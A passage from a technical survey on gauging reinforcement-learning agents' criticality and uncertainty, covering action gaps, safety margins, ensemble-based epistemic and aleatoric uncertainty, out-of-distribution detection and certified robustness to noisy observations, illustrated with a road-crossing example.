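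If a policy follows the softmax rule, the logarithms of its probabilities would match the description more closely. The logarithm of the highest probability minus the logarithm of the lowest equals the gap between the best and worst Q-values, divided by the temperature. A user could therefore calculate the intended measure from the policy alone, except for its scale, which depends on the unknown temperature.

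### Gaps computed from wrong values

All of these gaps use the agent's own estimates, so they can be too large or too small. For example, after ten successful crossings, the Q-learning agent's estimate for north is about 65. If it has never tried another move from the last lane, the other three estimates are still at their starting value of 0, so the estimated action gap is about 65 when the true gap is 11. If the agent keeps going north, the estimated gap approaches 100, because it never tries the moves that would correct the other estimates.

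The estimated gap can also be far too small. When an agent has almost never seen an observation, all four estimates are still close to their starting values, so the gap is near zero however dangerous the situation is. This can easily happen in the upper right cell of the table, where the agent varies its moves because it hasn't learned that only one is safe. A warning system based on the estimated gap would miss the case where help is most useful.

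An agent can perform well despite such errors because it only has to rank the best action first. Farahmand's result shows that it can do nearly as well as possible while its Q-values are still far from correct.

Huang and colleagues suggest having a person compare the agent's critical states with their own judgement of which states are critical. A self-driving car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical has missed something basic about driving. Treating slowing down as critical when the car in front is still far away is also a sign of faulty learning. This check requires someone who knows the task well, and the result depends on that person's opinion.

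### Checking the gap against lost reward

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the person's opinion with a simulation. They define the *true criticality* of a moment as the reward an agent would lose, on average, if it acted at random for the next n steps and then returned to its policy:

c(t, n) = E[reward under the policy] − E[reward after n random actions from time t]

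For a greedy agent with accurate Q-values, true criticality for one random action equals the best Q-value minus the average, the quantity in Huang and colleagues' definition. Grushin and colleagues considered using the variance of the reward instead, but found that it can rank situations in the wrong order. In their example, an agent has 21 actions and its policy picks one worth 100. If the other 20 are each worth −100, choosing any of them instead lowers the reward by 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 actions are instead worth −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random choice lowers the reward by only 100 on average, yet the variance is about 3,667.

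Measuring true criticality requires simulating what happens next many times, which is too slow to do while an agent is operating. Grushin and colleagues therefore tested whether a quicker measure, which they call a proxy, could stand in for it. They trained two agents on each of two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. One agent used APE-X, an algorithm that learns Q-values, and its proxy was the highest Q-value minus the lowest, the same as importance in HIGHLIGHTS. The other used A3C, which learns action probabilities, and its proxy was the logarithm of the highest probability minus the logarithm of the lowest.

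For each agent, the researchers ran 1,000 games and selected one moment from each. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of proxy values, since high values were rare. They then replayed each moment with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 random actions, at least ten times for each number, and compared the discounted reward over the next 459 steps. Collecting the data for all four agents took about a week on one computer.

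The proxies were noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action usually had little effect unless the proxy was above 5, while 16 random actions did noticeable damage even when the proxy was about 1. Many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality near zero. Even an agent that plays almost perfectly can have an unreliable proxy. The A3C agent in Pong averaged at least 20 of a possible 21 points, but its proxy underestimated true criticality over part of the proxy's range.

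To allow for this noise, Grushin and colleagues convert each proxy value into a *safety margin*, which first appeared in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The margin is the largest number of random actions the agent can take while, with about 95 percent confidence, the expected loss stays within a limit set by the user. If the limit is one point, a margin of 4 means that the agent will probably lose no more than one point by taking four random actions. This is easier to interpret than a difference between Q-values. If the proxy is poor, the margins become small, so safe moments look dangerous.

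The researchers tested the estimated limits on the loss on 200 moments per agent that they had left out of the calculation. The limits held in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the agent and the number of random actions. The researchers' rough bound on the possible error is wider, at 8 to 10 percentage points, because few moments had high proxy values.

They also looked at the moments just before the Beamrider agents died, in 100 games each. One step before death, the A3C agent's average margin was 0.53 with a limit of half a point, compared with 3.09 over whole games. Its proxy was among the highest 5 percent of all values in 47 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the APE-X agent. If the proxy had no connection with death, both figures would be about 5 percent.

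Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5 percent of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. But no one supervised the agents in this experiment, and a warning one step before a loss leaves very little time to intervene. Atari agents usually make about 15 decisions a second, so even four steps last about a quarter of a second. Four steps before a loss, the A3C agent's average margin was still well below its overall average, but the APE-X agent's was 0.99, no lower than its overall average of 0.97.

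Using true criticality to explain the result is also difficult, because it measures what the agent loses by departing from its policy and is therefore low when the policy itself is about to get the agent killed. By this definition, a high proxy value in those moments is a false alarm. Grushin and colleagues argue that the proxy still gives a useful warning because the agent learned its values from similar situations in which the choice mattered and it usually chose well. That is plausible for familiar dangers, but an agent in a new kind of danger has no such experience.

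## Uncertainty from lack of experience and uncertainty from chance

An agent's actions can vary because it lacks experience or because several actions are equally good, and its policy can have the same entropy in both cases. The policy's probabilities show which actions the agent prefers, but not how much experience those preferences are based on.

Uncertainty from too little experience is *epistemic*, and more data would reduce it. Uncertainty from chance in the environment, such as a gust of wind, is *aleatoric*, and it remains however much data the agent collects. The most common way to tell them apart is to train an *ensemble*, several models that learn the same task separately from different random starting points and often from different samples of the data. With plenty of data, the models should move towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, each model's answer depends more on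 its starting point and the few examples it saw, so the models tend to disagree.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has M members. For a given observation, member m takes action a with probability pₘ(a), and p̄(a) is the average of these probabilities over the members. The entropy of the averaged policy is

H(p̄) = −Σₐ p̄(a) ln p̄(a) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₐ pₘ(a) ln p̄(a)

The second step only writes out the first p̄(a) as an average. Since ln p̄(a) equals ln pₘ(a) − ln [pₘ(a)/p̄(a)], the sum separates into two parts:

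H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₐ pₘ(a) ln [pₘ(a)/p̄(a)]

The first part is the average entropy of the members. The second is their disagreement, which is never negative and is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. It is also the mutual information between the member and the action, which is how much an observer learns, on average, from one action about which member chose it.

With two members and two actions, the same averaged policy can arise in very different ways:

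| Probabilities of east and west | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, each member puts all its probability on a different move, so all of the entropy comes from disagreement. In the last row, both members give the moves equal probability, so none of the entropy comes from disagreement.

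*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used this kind of split to choose informative training data and to separate risk caused by errors in an agent's model from risk caused by noise. When the ensemble members predict what the environment will do, their average entropy measures chance. When they are policies, it measures how evenly they spread probability across actions, including any randomness added by an entropy bonus, so "aleatoric" is a misleading name for it in that case.

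For continuous actions, some designers measure distances between actions instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes Action-L2, which samples actions from a robot's policy and from each ensemble member and averages the distances between them. This average still partly reflects the spread within each policy. Suppose two possible actions are one unit apart. Two policies that are each certain of a different action have an average distance of 1, but two identical policies that choose each action half the time still have an average distance of 0.5.

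Two policies can also disagree when neither agent lacks experience. Suppose two greedy agents have learned that moving east and moving west are each worth about 79.1. If one estimates 79.2 for east and 79.0 for west, and the other estimates the reverse, they always choose different moves, so their policies disagree as much as possible. Their Q-values for each move differ by only 0.2, so comparing those gives a better idea of how much the agents have left to learn.

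### Disagreement about Q-values

For a given move, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the K members' estimates:

u(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ [Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)]²

Suppose four members estimate the value of going north at 99, 100, 100 and 101. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.7. If they estimate 60, 85, 110 and 145, the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is 31.

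Training an ensemble of separate networks multiplies the computation required by the number of networks, and the agent has to run all of them at each decision to get the variance. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) used 80 small networks in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, but 80 large ones would require a lot of computation.

Letting the members share most of one network takes less computation. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) modified DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates the values with a neural network. They split the last part of the network into ten "heads", each with its own Q-values and learning targets. The modified version ran only about 20 percent slower than DQN, but the shared layers made the heads less diverse.

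"Bootstrapped" refers to training each head on a different random sample of the data. But in their Atari experiments, Osband and colleagues found that performance was similar whatever share of the data each head received, so they gave every head all of it. The heads then differed because of their random starting weights and their separate targets. The researchers warn that relying on starting weights for diversity "will not work in all situations".

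Osband and colleagues designed the heads for exploration. At the start of each game, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the game ends, which lets it try a consistent plan. Across 49 Atari games, the agent reached human performance 30 percent faster than DQN on average. This shows that the differences between heads help an agent explore, but an agent can explore well even if the size of those differences poorly measures its ignorance.

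*Dropout* uses only one network. During training, the algorithm switches off a random selection of its units at each step. If this continues after training, the same observation gives slightly different Q-values on each pass, and their variance measures epistemic uncertainty. Training takes about as much computation as for an ordinary network, but each decision requires many passes. Charpentier and colleagues used 80, with a 20 percent chance of switching off each unit.

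The variance measures how sensitive the estimate is to losing parts of the network, not how little data the network has been trained on. The designer fixes the share of units that are switched off, so it doesn't change as the agent learns. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that dropout's uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate, and Osband and colleagues could not get useful estimates from dropout on a simple curve-fitting problem.

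### Why a spread of returns is not doubt about the action

An ordinary Q-value is the average return over everything that might follow a move. *Distributional* methods learn the whole range of possible returns, often as a list of quantiles. For example, the return is expected to fall below the 25 percent quantile a quarter of the time. These methods need only one network, with several outputs per action instead of one. The spread of the quantiles is a natural measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

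An agent can be sure what to do even when the returns from its best move are widely spread. Suppose going north succeeds 90 percent of the time, for a return of 100, and ends in a collision 10 percent of the time, for a return of −100. The average is 80 and the standard deviation is 60. If every other move is certain to end in a collision, north is the best move despite its large spread. If instead the only danger is a car to the north, east and west might each be certain to return 79.1. The spread for each is then zero, but the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

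Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small grid world in which an agent walks to a goal past a cliff. The agent loses a point per step and gains 10 at the goal. The short path runs along the ledge, where wind has a 5 percent chance of knocking the agent off. This path returns 4.8 on average, while the long path always returns 4. An agent that knows these figures has no doubt that the ledge earns more on average, but someone who wants to avoid falls might still prefer the long path. The spread of returns helps with that choice because it describes the risk of each path.

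What counts as chance also depends on what the agent observes. The frog in Frogger does not observe the speed of the cars, so a distributional agent would learn a wide spread of returns for some moves, and playing more games would not narrow that spread.

### Separating the two kinds with two networks

The spread of the learned quantiles has a further problem when data are scarce. A network that has hardly trained on a situation may give scattered quantiles for a move whose return never varies, so its ignorance looks like chance. Clements and colleagues separate the two by comparing networks. They define

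- epistemic uncertainty as the variance of each quantile across networks, averaged over the quantiles
- aleatoric uncertainty as the variance between quantiles after averaging each one across networks

The two add up to the total variance. Estimating them exactly would take many networks, but Clements and colleagues showed that two, A and B, give estimates that are correct on average:

epistemic = ½ × average of (A's quantile − B's quantile)²

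aleatoric = covariance between A's quantiles and B's quantiles

The covariance works because real chance gives both networks the same pattern of low and high quantiles, whereas errors from lack of data should be unrelated. Suppose each network learns three quantiles for going north:

| Situation | Network A | Network B | Variance of A's quantiles | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
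| Familiar, return varies | 60, 80, 100 | 61, 79, 101 | 267 | 0.5 | 267 |
| Unfamiliar, return is fixed | 40, 100, 70 | 90, 90, 60 | 600 | 450 | 0 |

Judging by network A alone, the second situation is the riskier one. With network B for comparison, the scatter turns out to be ignorance. (The numbers make the covariance exactly zero. With so few quantiles it would usually miss by some amount, and it can even be negative.)

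In the cliff world, Clements and colleagues trained two versions of an agent that avoids moves with high aleatoric uncertainty, using 30 random seeds for each. The version that measured this uncertainty by the variance of a single set of quantiles overestimated it, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often than the version that used the covariance. Both versions eventually found the safe path, so the variance measure was most harmful early in training, when the agents had little data.

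The method adds two networks to the one that estimates the values, and it measures only part of the agent's uncertainty from lack of experience. Q-learning agents learn from targets that include their own estimate for the next observation, and both extra networks receive the same targets. If that estimate is wrong, the two networks can agree on the wrong value. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only this "one-step" uncertainty, but argue that it still identifies the moves an agent has rarely tried. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies the same split to a larger ensemble of distributional agents.

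### Familiarity and Stochasticity in IxDRL

The IxDRL toolkit has a separate score for each kind of uncertainty. For *Familiarity*, it uses an ensemble of K models that predict the next observation from the current one and the action the agent took. If d(i, j) is the distance between the predictions of models i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

F = 1 − (2/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

The measure is 1 when all the models predict the same thing and falls as their predictions differ more. Sequeira and Gervasio use the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers. The predictions (1, 2) and (2, 4) therefore count as identical, even though every number in the second is twice as large.

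Familiarity with what will happen next is different from certainty about which move is best. An agent trapped between four cars may predict every collision exactly and still have no good move. An agent on an empty road may be sure that it should go north even though its models disagree about which cars will appear behind it. The score also covers only the action the agent took, not the alternatives.

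Models that predict observations can also agree when something important is hidden. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) makes this point about an ensemble for autonomous driving. If a parked truck hides another vehicle, the visible part of the scene may be easy enough to predict that the models agree about it.

Of the three agents in the IxDRL study, only the Hopper robot had the ensemble needed to measure Familiarity. Its Familiarity score was near the maximum, but it was tested in the same simulator it was trained in, so this result does not show that the score would fall in a new environment.

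*Stochasticity* uses the return distributions of a distributional agent. For each action, the toolkit computes Leik's dispersion index D, which is 0 if all the probability lies on one value and 1 if half of it lies at each end of the range. The score is the average over all actions of

1 − 4 |D − 0.5|

This score is −1 when D is 0, rises to 1 when D is 0.5, and falls back to −1 when D is 1. The Breakout agent's distributions cover 51 values from −10 to 10. An even spread over all of them scores about 0.96, but an even split between −10 and 10 scores −1, the same as a return that never varies. A user who wants to find the biggest gambles would do better to look at D itself. Averaging over actions can also give a safe move a high score if the moves the agent would never make are risky.

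A result from Breakout shows that the Stochasticity score can be hard to interpret. Sequeira and Gervasio sorted 1,000 runs into five groups by the similarity of their scores. The group with the highest Stochasticity contained 70 runs in which the ball got above the wall and destroyed bricks from there. All 70 lasted 740 steps and earned 359 points, so chance can hardly have affected them. They suggest that, while its moves had no effect, the agent received different rewards in situations that looked the same to it. The uncertainty would then come from the agent's inability to tell those situations apart rather than from chance in the game.

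### Tests on unfamiliar observations

If epistemic uncertainty measures lack of experience, it should be higher for observations unlike those in training. Researchers usually test this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar observation gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Charpentier and colleagues tested four methods on DQN agents in three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. They trained each kind of agent with five random seeds. To create unfamiliar observations, they replaced everything the agent received with random noise, then compared the uncertainty over ten noise episodes and ten normal ones.

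The ensemble and dropout did poorly at telling noise from normal play. This failure is serious because pure noise should be among the easiest things to detect. In a further test on the pole task, ensembles of 10 to 80 networks all gave about the same results.

The two other methods, deep kernel learning and PostNet, detected the noise very well. Deep kernel learning compares a network's internal summary of an observation with a set of learned reference points, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. It does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. PostNet, an "evidential" method, estimates how densely the training observations fall around the current one, and its uncertainty is higher where they are sparse. It was the only method whose epistemic uncertainty fell during training, as it should when an agent gains experience.

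The theory behind both methods guarantees high uncertainty only for observations very far from the training data, not for cases where the observations look normal but the effects of the agent's actions have changed. When Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the actions instead of the observations, the change was hard to detect with any of the four methods.

Results on images suggest the opposite. *probly* (2026) tested many methods on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, averaging over three runs. Ensembles were clearly better than a single network at spotting unfamiliar images, while evidential methods, including PostNet, were among the worst. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on another set of images and found that mutual information, the disagreement term derived above, worked best.

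The difference may be due to the type of learning, since an image classifier has fixed correct labels while a DQN agent learns from its own changing estimates. It may also be due to the inputs, because a few numbers from a simulator are far simpler than a photograph. Neither set of experiments isolates the cause. A designer therefore can't assume that a method's ranking on images will hold for an agent.

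Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used more realistic faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of one DQN agent that had learned to land a spacecraft. In each new run of up to 500 steps, they introduced one fault at step 166. The nine faults included noisy sensors, delayed observations and an engine that sticks. They did 20 runs for each fault and compared the scores after the fault with those from the same steps of a normal run.

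| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble (PEDM) | Error in predicting the next observation | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over several steps | 0.839 |
| Density estimate | Rarity of what the detector receives | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance among predictions | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing its input | 0.705 |

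The other three detectors scored between 0.495 and 0.649. Disagreement was somewhat informative, but it did no better on average than a simple estimate of how rare the input was. The results cover one agent in one task, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark, so small differences between detectors mean little.

The gap between PEDM and disagreement is larger, probably because PEDM also uses the observation that follows the action. Both methods use an ensemble to predict that observation, but PEDM then compares its sampled predictions with the actual result and uses the smallest error as its score. If an engine suddenly becomes twice as strong, models trained on normal flights may all predict the same movement, so they do not disagree and only the actual movement reveals the fault. However, PEDM can give a warning only after the agent has acted, while disagreement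 is available beforehand.

### When the members agree and are all wrong

The engine fault shows that agreement among an ensemble's members is not evidence that they are right. They can also agree because they have learned nothing. Suppose ten Q-learning agents each keep a table of values that all start at 0. For an observation that none of them has met, all ten estimates are 0, so the variance is 0 even though the agents know nothing about that observation. After a few visits their estimates diverge, so the measured uncertainty rises with experience. Random starting values avoid this failure, but someone has to decide how far apart they should be.

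*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that neural-network ensembles have the same difficulty. If the training objective allows only one solution, every member converges to it and the disagreement disappears, even though epistemic uncertainty remains. If many solutions fit the data, each member keeps traces of its random starting weights, and the disagreement reflects the size of those weights. In a simplified case, doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the measured variance, although the data and the true uncertainty are unchanged. Ensembles in practice fall between these extremes.

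*UNIQ* (2026), which develops a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, takes the more common view that variance among members is a reliable sign of unfamiliar regions. It notes that the scale of the variance depends on the task, so it rescales the variance. Rescaling can correct variances that are all too high or too low, but it can't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar observations if the members agree about both.

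A threshold on ensemble disagreement can fail to separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines a method in which an agent learns to copy an expert and loses reward whenever an ensemble of policies disagrees too much. The threshold is a high quantile of the ensemble's variance on the expert's data. For one type of learner, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the agent received nearly the same positive reward everywhere. The reward alone cannot show whether the agent kept close to the expert's behaviour or the policies agreed in places the expert had never visited.

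*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared disagreement with actual errors in world models, which are networks that predict the consequences of actions so that an agent can plan. Predictions with more disagreement tended to have larger errors near the training data, but the relationship weakened further away, where a warning would be most useful. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking of errors worse on new groups of test cases, although disagreement alone remained informative there.

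Adding members to the ensemble does not correct a mistake that all of them share. For example, the mistyped reward that makes the road-crossing agent turn back at the last lane would mislead every member in the same way. With enough training, their Q-values will agree closely, and if the road is empty, the return will not vary either. Both kinds of measured uncertainty will then be close to zero, even though the move is wrong.

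## Noise between the observation and the executed action

The measures in the previous sections cover only the steps from the observation to the agent's choice of action. Before those steps, a sensor can give a wrong distance, or information can be missing from the observation. Afterwards, a motor can carry out something other than the command. An agent's certainty is therefore only useful if the whole path from the world to the executed action is reliable.

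### How far an observation can change

Suppose the road-crossing agent is in the next-to-last lane and also receives x, the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the lane ahead. Its network gives stepping east a Q-value of 79.1 for any x, and computes

Q(north) = 89 − 63 max(0, 3 − x)

Going north is worth 89 if the car is at least three lengths away and −100 if it is alongside. When the distance x is 3 car lengths, a greedy agent goes north because north is worth 9.9 more than east. It switches to east when x falls below 2.84, so an error of 0.16 car lengths is enough to change its move.

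The observation error needed to change the move depends on the gap between the Q-values and on how quickly they change with the observation. The Q-values for a single observation show the gap but not that rate. If Q(north) fell a tenth as fast, the gap at x = 3 would still be 9.9, but changing the move would take an error of about 1.6.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) counts an action as certified if the agent would still choose it for every observation within a given set around the true state. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) notes that the environment's next state depends on the true state and the action, so a disturbed observation has no effect at that step if the action stays the same. When actions are continuous, almost any disturbance changes them slightly, so the 2020 paper limits the size of the change instead.

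### Choosing the action with the best worst case

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses similar mathematics to choose an action. Its method, CARRL, computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all states within ±ε of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. With ε = 0.5 in the example, the true distance could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. The worst-case Q-value is 57.5 for north and 79.1 for east, so the agent goes east.

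To find these bounds, the method passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input could be positive or negative, as with 3 − x here, the method replaces the unit's bent curve with one straight line above it and one below. The result is quick to compute and never higher than the true worst case. It is exact for the single unit in this example, but in a large network the errors from many lines add up, so the agent may reject a safe action.

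Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a limit on how much value the chosen action can lose compared with the best action for the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one, which here is 89 − 79.1 = 9.9. They suggest setting ε from the sensor's data sheet, for example to two standard deviations of its error, which covers about 95 percent of cases. They also note that an ordinary certificate would only flag going north as fragile, while the agent still has to act. For a person supervising the agent, though, the flag may be the more useful output.

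Lütjens and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, capped at 200. Uniform noise of up to 0.25 on every input lowered an ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. The guarantee doesn't explain this gain, because the noise was up to five times ε. If the noise on the four inputs was independent, the true state was within the range the guarantee covers only about once in 600 steps.

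In a second task, the agent had to avoid a moving obstacle. Raising ε reduced collisions, but above about 0.1 the agent ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think the range then included states far from the training data, where the Q-values were inaccurate. Both papers assume the network has learned the correct Q-values, so their bounds don't account for errors in those values.

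### Averaging over random noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, calculate how large a disturbance can be before the action might change. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, average the Q-values for each action and let the agent take the action with the highest average. This "smoothed" policy is guaranteed to keep its action for any disturbance up to a size of

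r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

In the example, with x = 3 and σ = 0.25, the averages are 82.7 for north and 79.1 for east. Q-values run from −100 to 89, so q₁ is 0.967 and q₂ is 0.948, which gives a radius r of about 0.027. The smoothed agent keeps going north until the error reaches about 0.10, so the guarantee is conservative. The radius also depends on the assumed range of Q-values. Widening the range to −100 to 100 halves the radius to 0.013, although the agent is the same. Wu and colleagues have to estimate this range from a sample of states.

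More smoothing makes the Q-values change more gradually but also narrows the gap between the top two, so the best σ depends on the task. Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on several tasks, including the Atari games Freeway and Pong. The certified radii were much larger in Freeway. In Pong, the radii rose and fell periodically for every training method. Wu and colleagues give the ball flying towards the paddle as an example of a "confident state".

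### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to train agents to tolerate more noise. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reported that earlier smoothed agents earned low rewards even with clean observations and that previous tests had overestimated their robustness. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to have a wider gap between the top two Q-values under noise. This raised the guaranteed average reward by up to a factor of two in one version of the pole-balancing task, with smaller gains in Atari games. As with Bellemare and colleagues' changed learning rule, the wider gap comes partly from the training.

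In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) measured the certified radius alongside actual success. Four agents with the same policy had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, each seeing only a small window around itself. Ahmed did 30 runs for each of 21 settings of sensor noise and deliberate attack.

| Training | Success, clean observations | Success, worst setting | Mean certified radius |
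|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Against disturbed observations | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| The same, then fine-tuned for a larger radius during play | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, then trained for a larger radius on another agent's recorded runs | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius performed worst, both with clean observations and in the worst setting. A policy can be stable because it responds too little to its observations, and the radius does not measure whether the action is right. In addition, the radius is for a smoothed version of each policy. Ahmed did not recommend using the smoothed versions because smoothing lowered success with clean observations to about 65 percent.

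Other certificates guarantee a minimum total reward instead of an action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) computes a guarantee that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. To make the calculation manageable, it assumes that the disturbance occurs only at the first step. Training agents to avoid risk raised the guaranteed value up to a point, after which the agents became too cautious. This kind of guarantee can help someone decide whether to deploy an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent's next action is stable.

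### When two situations look the same

Even a perfect sensor can leave out something that matters. Suppose the road-crossing agent receives only that a car is near in the lane ahead, not its speed. In 70 percent of such cases the car is slow and going north is worth 89, and in the other 30 percent it is fast and going north ends in a collision, worth −100. Going east is worth 79.1 either way. An agent without memory cannot tell the cases apart, so its Q-value for north is the average:

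0.7 × 89 + 0.3 × (−100) = 32.3

A greedy agent therefore always goes east. Its evenness is 0, but east is the wrong move 70 percent of the time, and each mistake loses it 9.9. Always going north would be wrong only 30 percent of the time, but those mistakes would be fatal. No policy without memory can be wrong less than 30 percent of the time.

If only 3 percent of the cars are fast, the Q-value of north rises to about 83 and the agent always goes north. Its actions are again fully concentrated, but 3 percent of these moves kill it. In both versions the agent makes the best choice it can with the information it receives.

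The obstacle-avoidance task of Lütjens and colleagues has the same problem. The agent observes the other agent's position, velocity and size, but not its goal or whether it will give way. A bound on position errors doesn't account for either of these unknowns.

The spread of returns that a distributional agent learns for going north could reveal part of the problem, but only if the user also looks at the moves the agent rejects. Going east always returns 79.1, even when most hidden cars are slow enough to make it the wrong move.

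Sensor noise can also make different states look alike, and an adversary can do so on purpose. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies an adversary that knows the true state and chooses the agent's observation from a set of similar ones. It calculates approximate solutions for policies that use past observations, whereas most earlier work considered only policies without memory. According to a summary of earlier results in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), the best policy against such an adversary may need memory or randomness. Scattered actions can therefore be a sensible response to unreliable observations, and concentrating them could make the agent easier to exploit.

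### When the environment carries out another action

The Atari emulator that researchers use is deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always has the same result. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence without responding to the screen. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced *sticky actions*. At every frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the last action it executed instead of executing the one the agent has just chosen.

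Suppose the road-crossing environment has a 25 percent chance at every step of repeating the agent's last executed move instead of the one it chooses. There are cars on every side of the agent except the north, and its policy always chooses north. If its last executed move was east, it has a 25 percent chance of going east again and crashing. Choosing north is then worth only 0.75 × 89 + 0.25 × (−100), or about 42, instead of 89. If its last move was north, repeating it does no harm. The risk therefore depends on the previous move, which the observation may not include.

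The effect is smaller when the agent decides less often. If it chooses an action every fourth frame, the choice has no effect only if the emulator repeats the old action for all four frames, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. More often, the new action starts one frame late. An agent can also learn to allow for the delay. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an agent on a pyramid that can stop moving before it lands on the edge, because the old move is unlikely to continue long enough to carry it off.

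*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turns sticky actions on by default, although they typically lower scores. Sticky actions can also make the recorded action differ from the executed one. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports slightly lower average scores with sticky actions and attributes the drop to this mismatch, which gave part of the agent incorrect training data.

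A count-based measure of execution certainty has the same difficulty. Suppose an agent always chooses north after a certain observation, and its previous move was north half the time and east the other half. It then moves north 87.5 percent of the time and east 12.5 percent. The evenness is 0 if the user counts chosen moves and 0.27 if they count executed ones. The value of 0 describes the policy, while 0.27 is more useful for predicting what will happen.

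### What the policy's probabilities can detect

A measure based on the policy's probabilities, such as evenness, doesn't reliably detect any of these problems when computed from a single observation. It can detect sensitivity to sensor noise if the user adds realistic noise to the observation many times and averages the resulting probabilities. In the example with x = 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the greedy agent goes north for 74 percent of the noisy copies and east for the rest, so its evenness rises from 0 to 0.42. The user can also use the 74 percent to calculate the distance to the point where the agent switches actions. Ahmed's formula for the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of copies that lead to the usual action, and it gives about 0.16. The formula gives the exact distance here because the agent has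 only one switching point.

If the observation does not include a car's speed, a policy without memory gives the same probabilities for a fast car as for a slow one. Adding noise does not reveal the speed, so finding the resulting error requires outcomes or additional information about the state. Execution errors happen after the policy has produced its probabilities, and detecting them requires a log of both the chosen and the executed action.

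## Whether a confidence score is accurate

A confidence score can be accurate as the probability of one event and badly wrong as the probability of another. Suppose an agent goes north for 74 percent of the noisy copies of an observation, and the screen shows "confidence 0.74". Anyone can check this score by counting how often the agent goes north when its sensor has that much noise. But someone who sees only the number may read it as the chance that north is the right move, or that the agent will get across the road.

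### What the score is a probability of

A confidence score can refer to whether the agent will take a certain action, whether that action is the best one available, or whether the whole run will succeed. In the road-crossing task, the true probabilities of these events can be far apart:

| Situation | Move | The agent will take it | No other move is better | The run will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
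| A car is to the north, and the agent steps east or west at random | East | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
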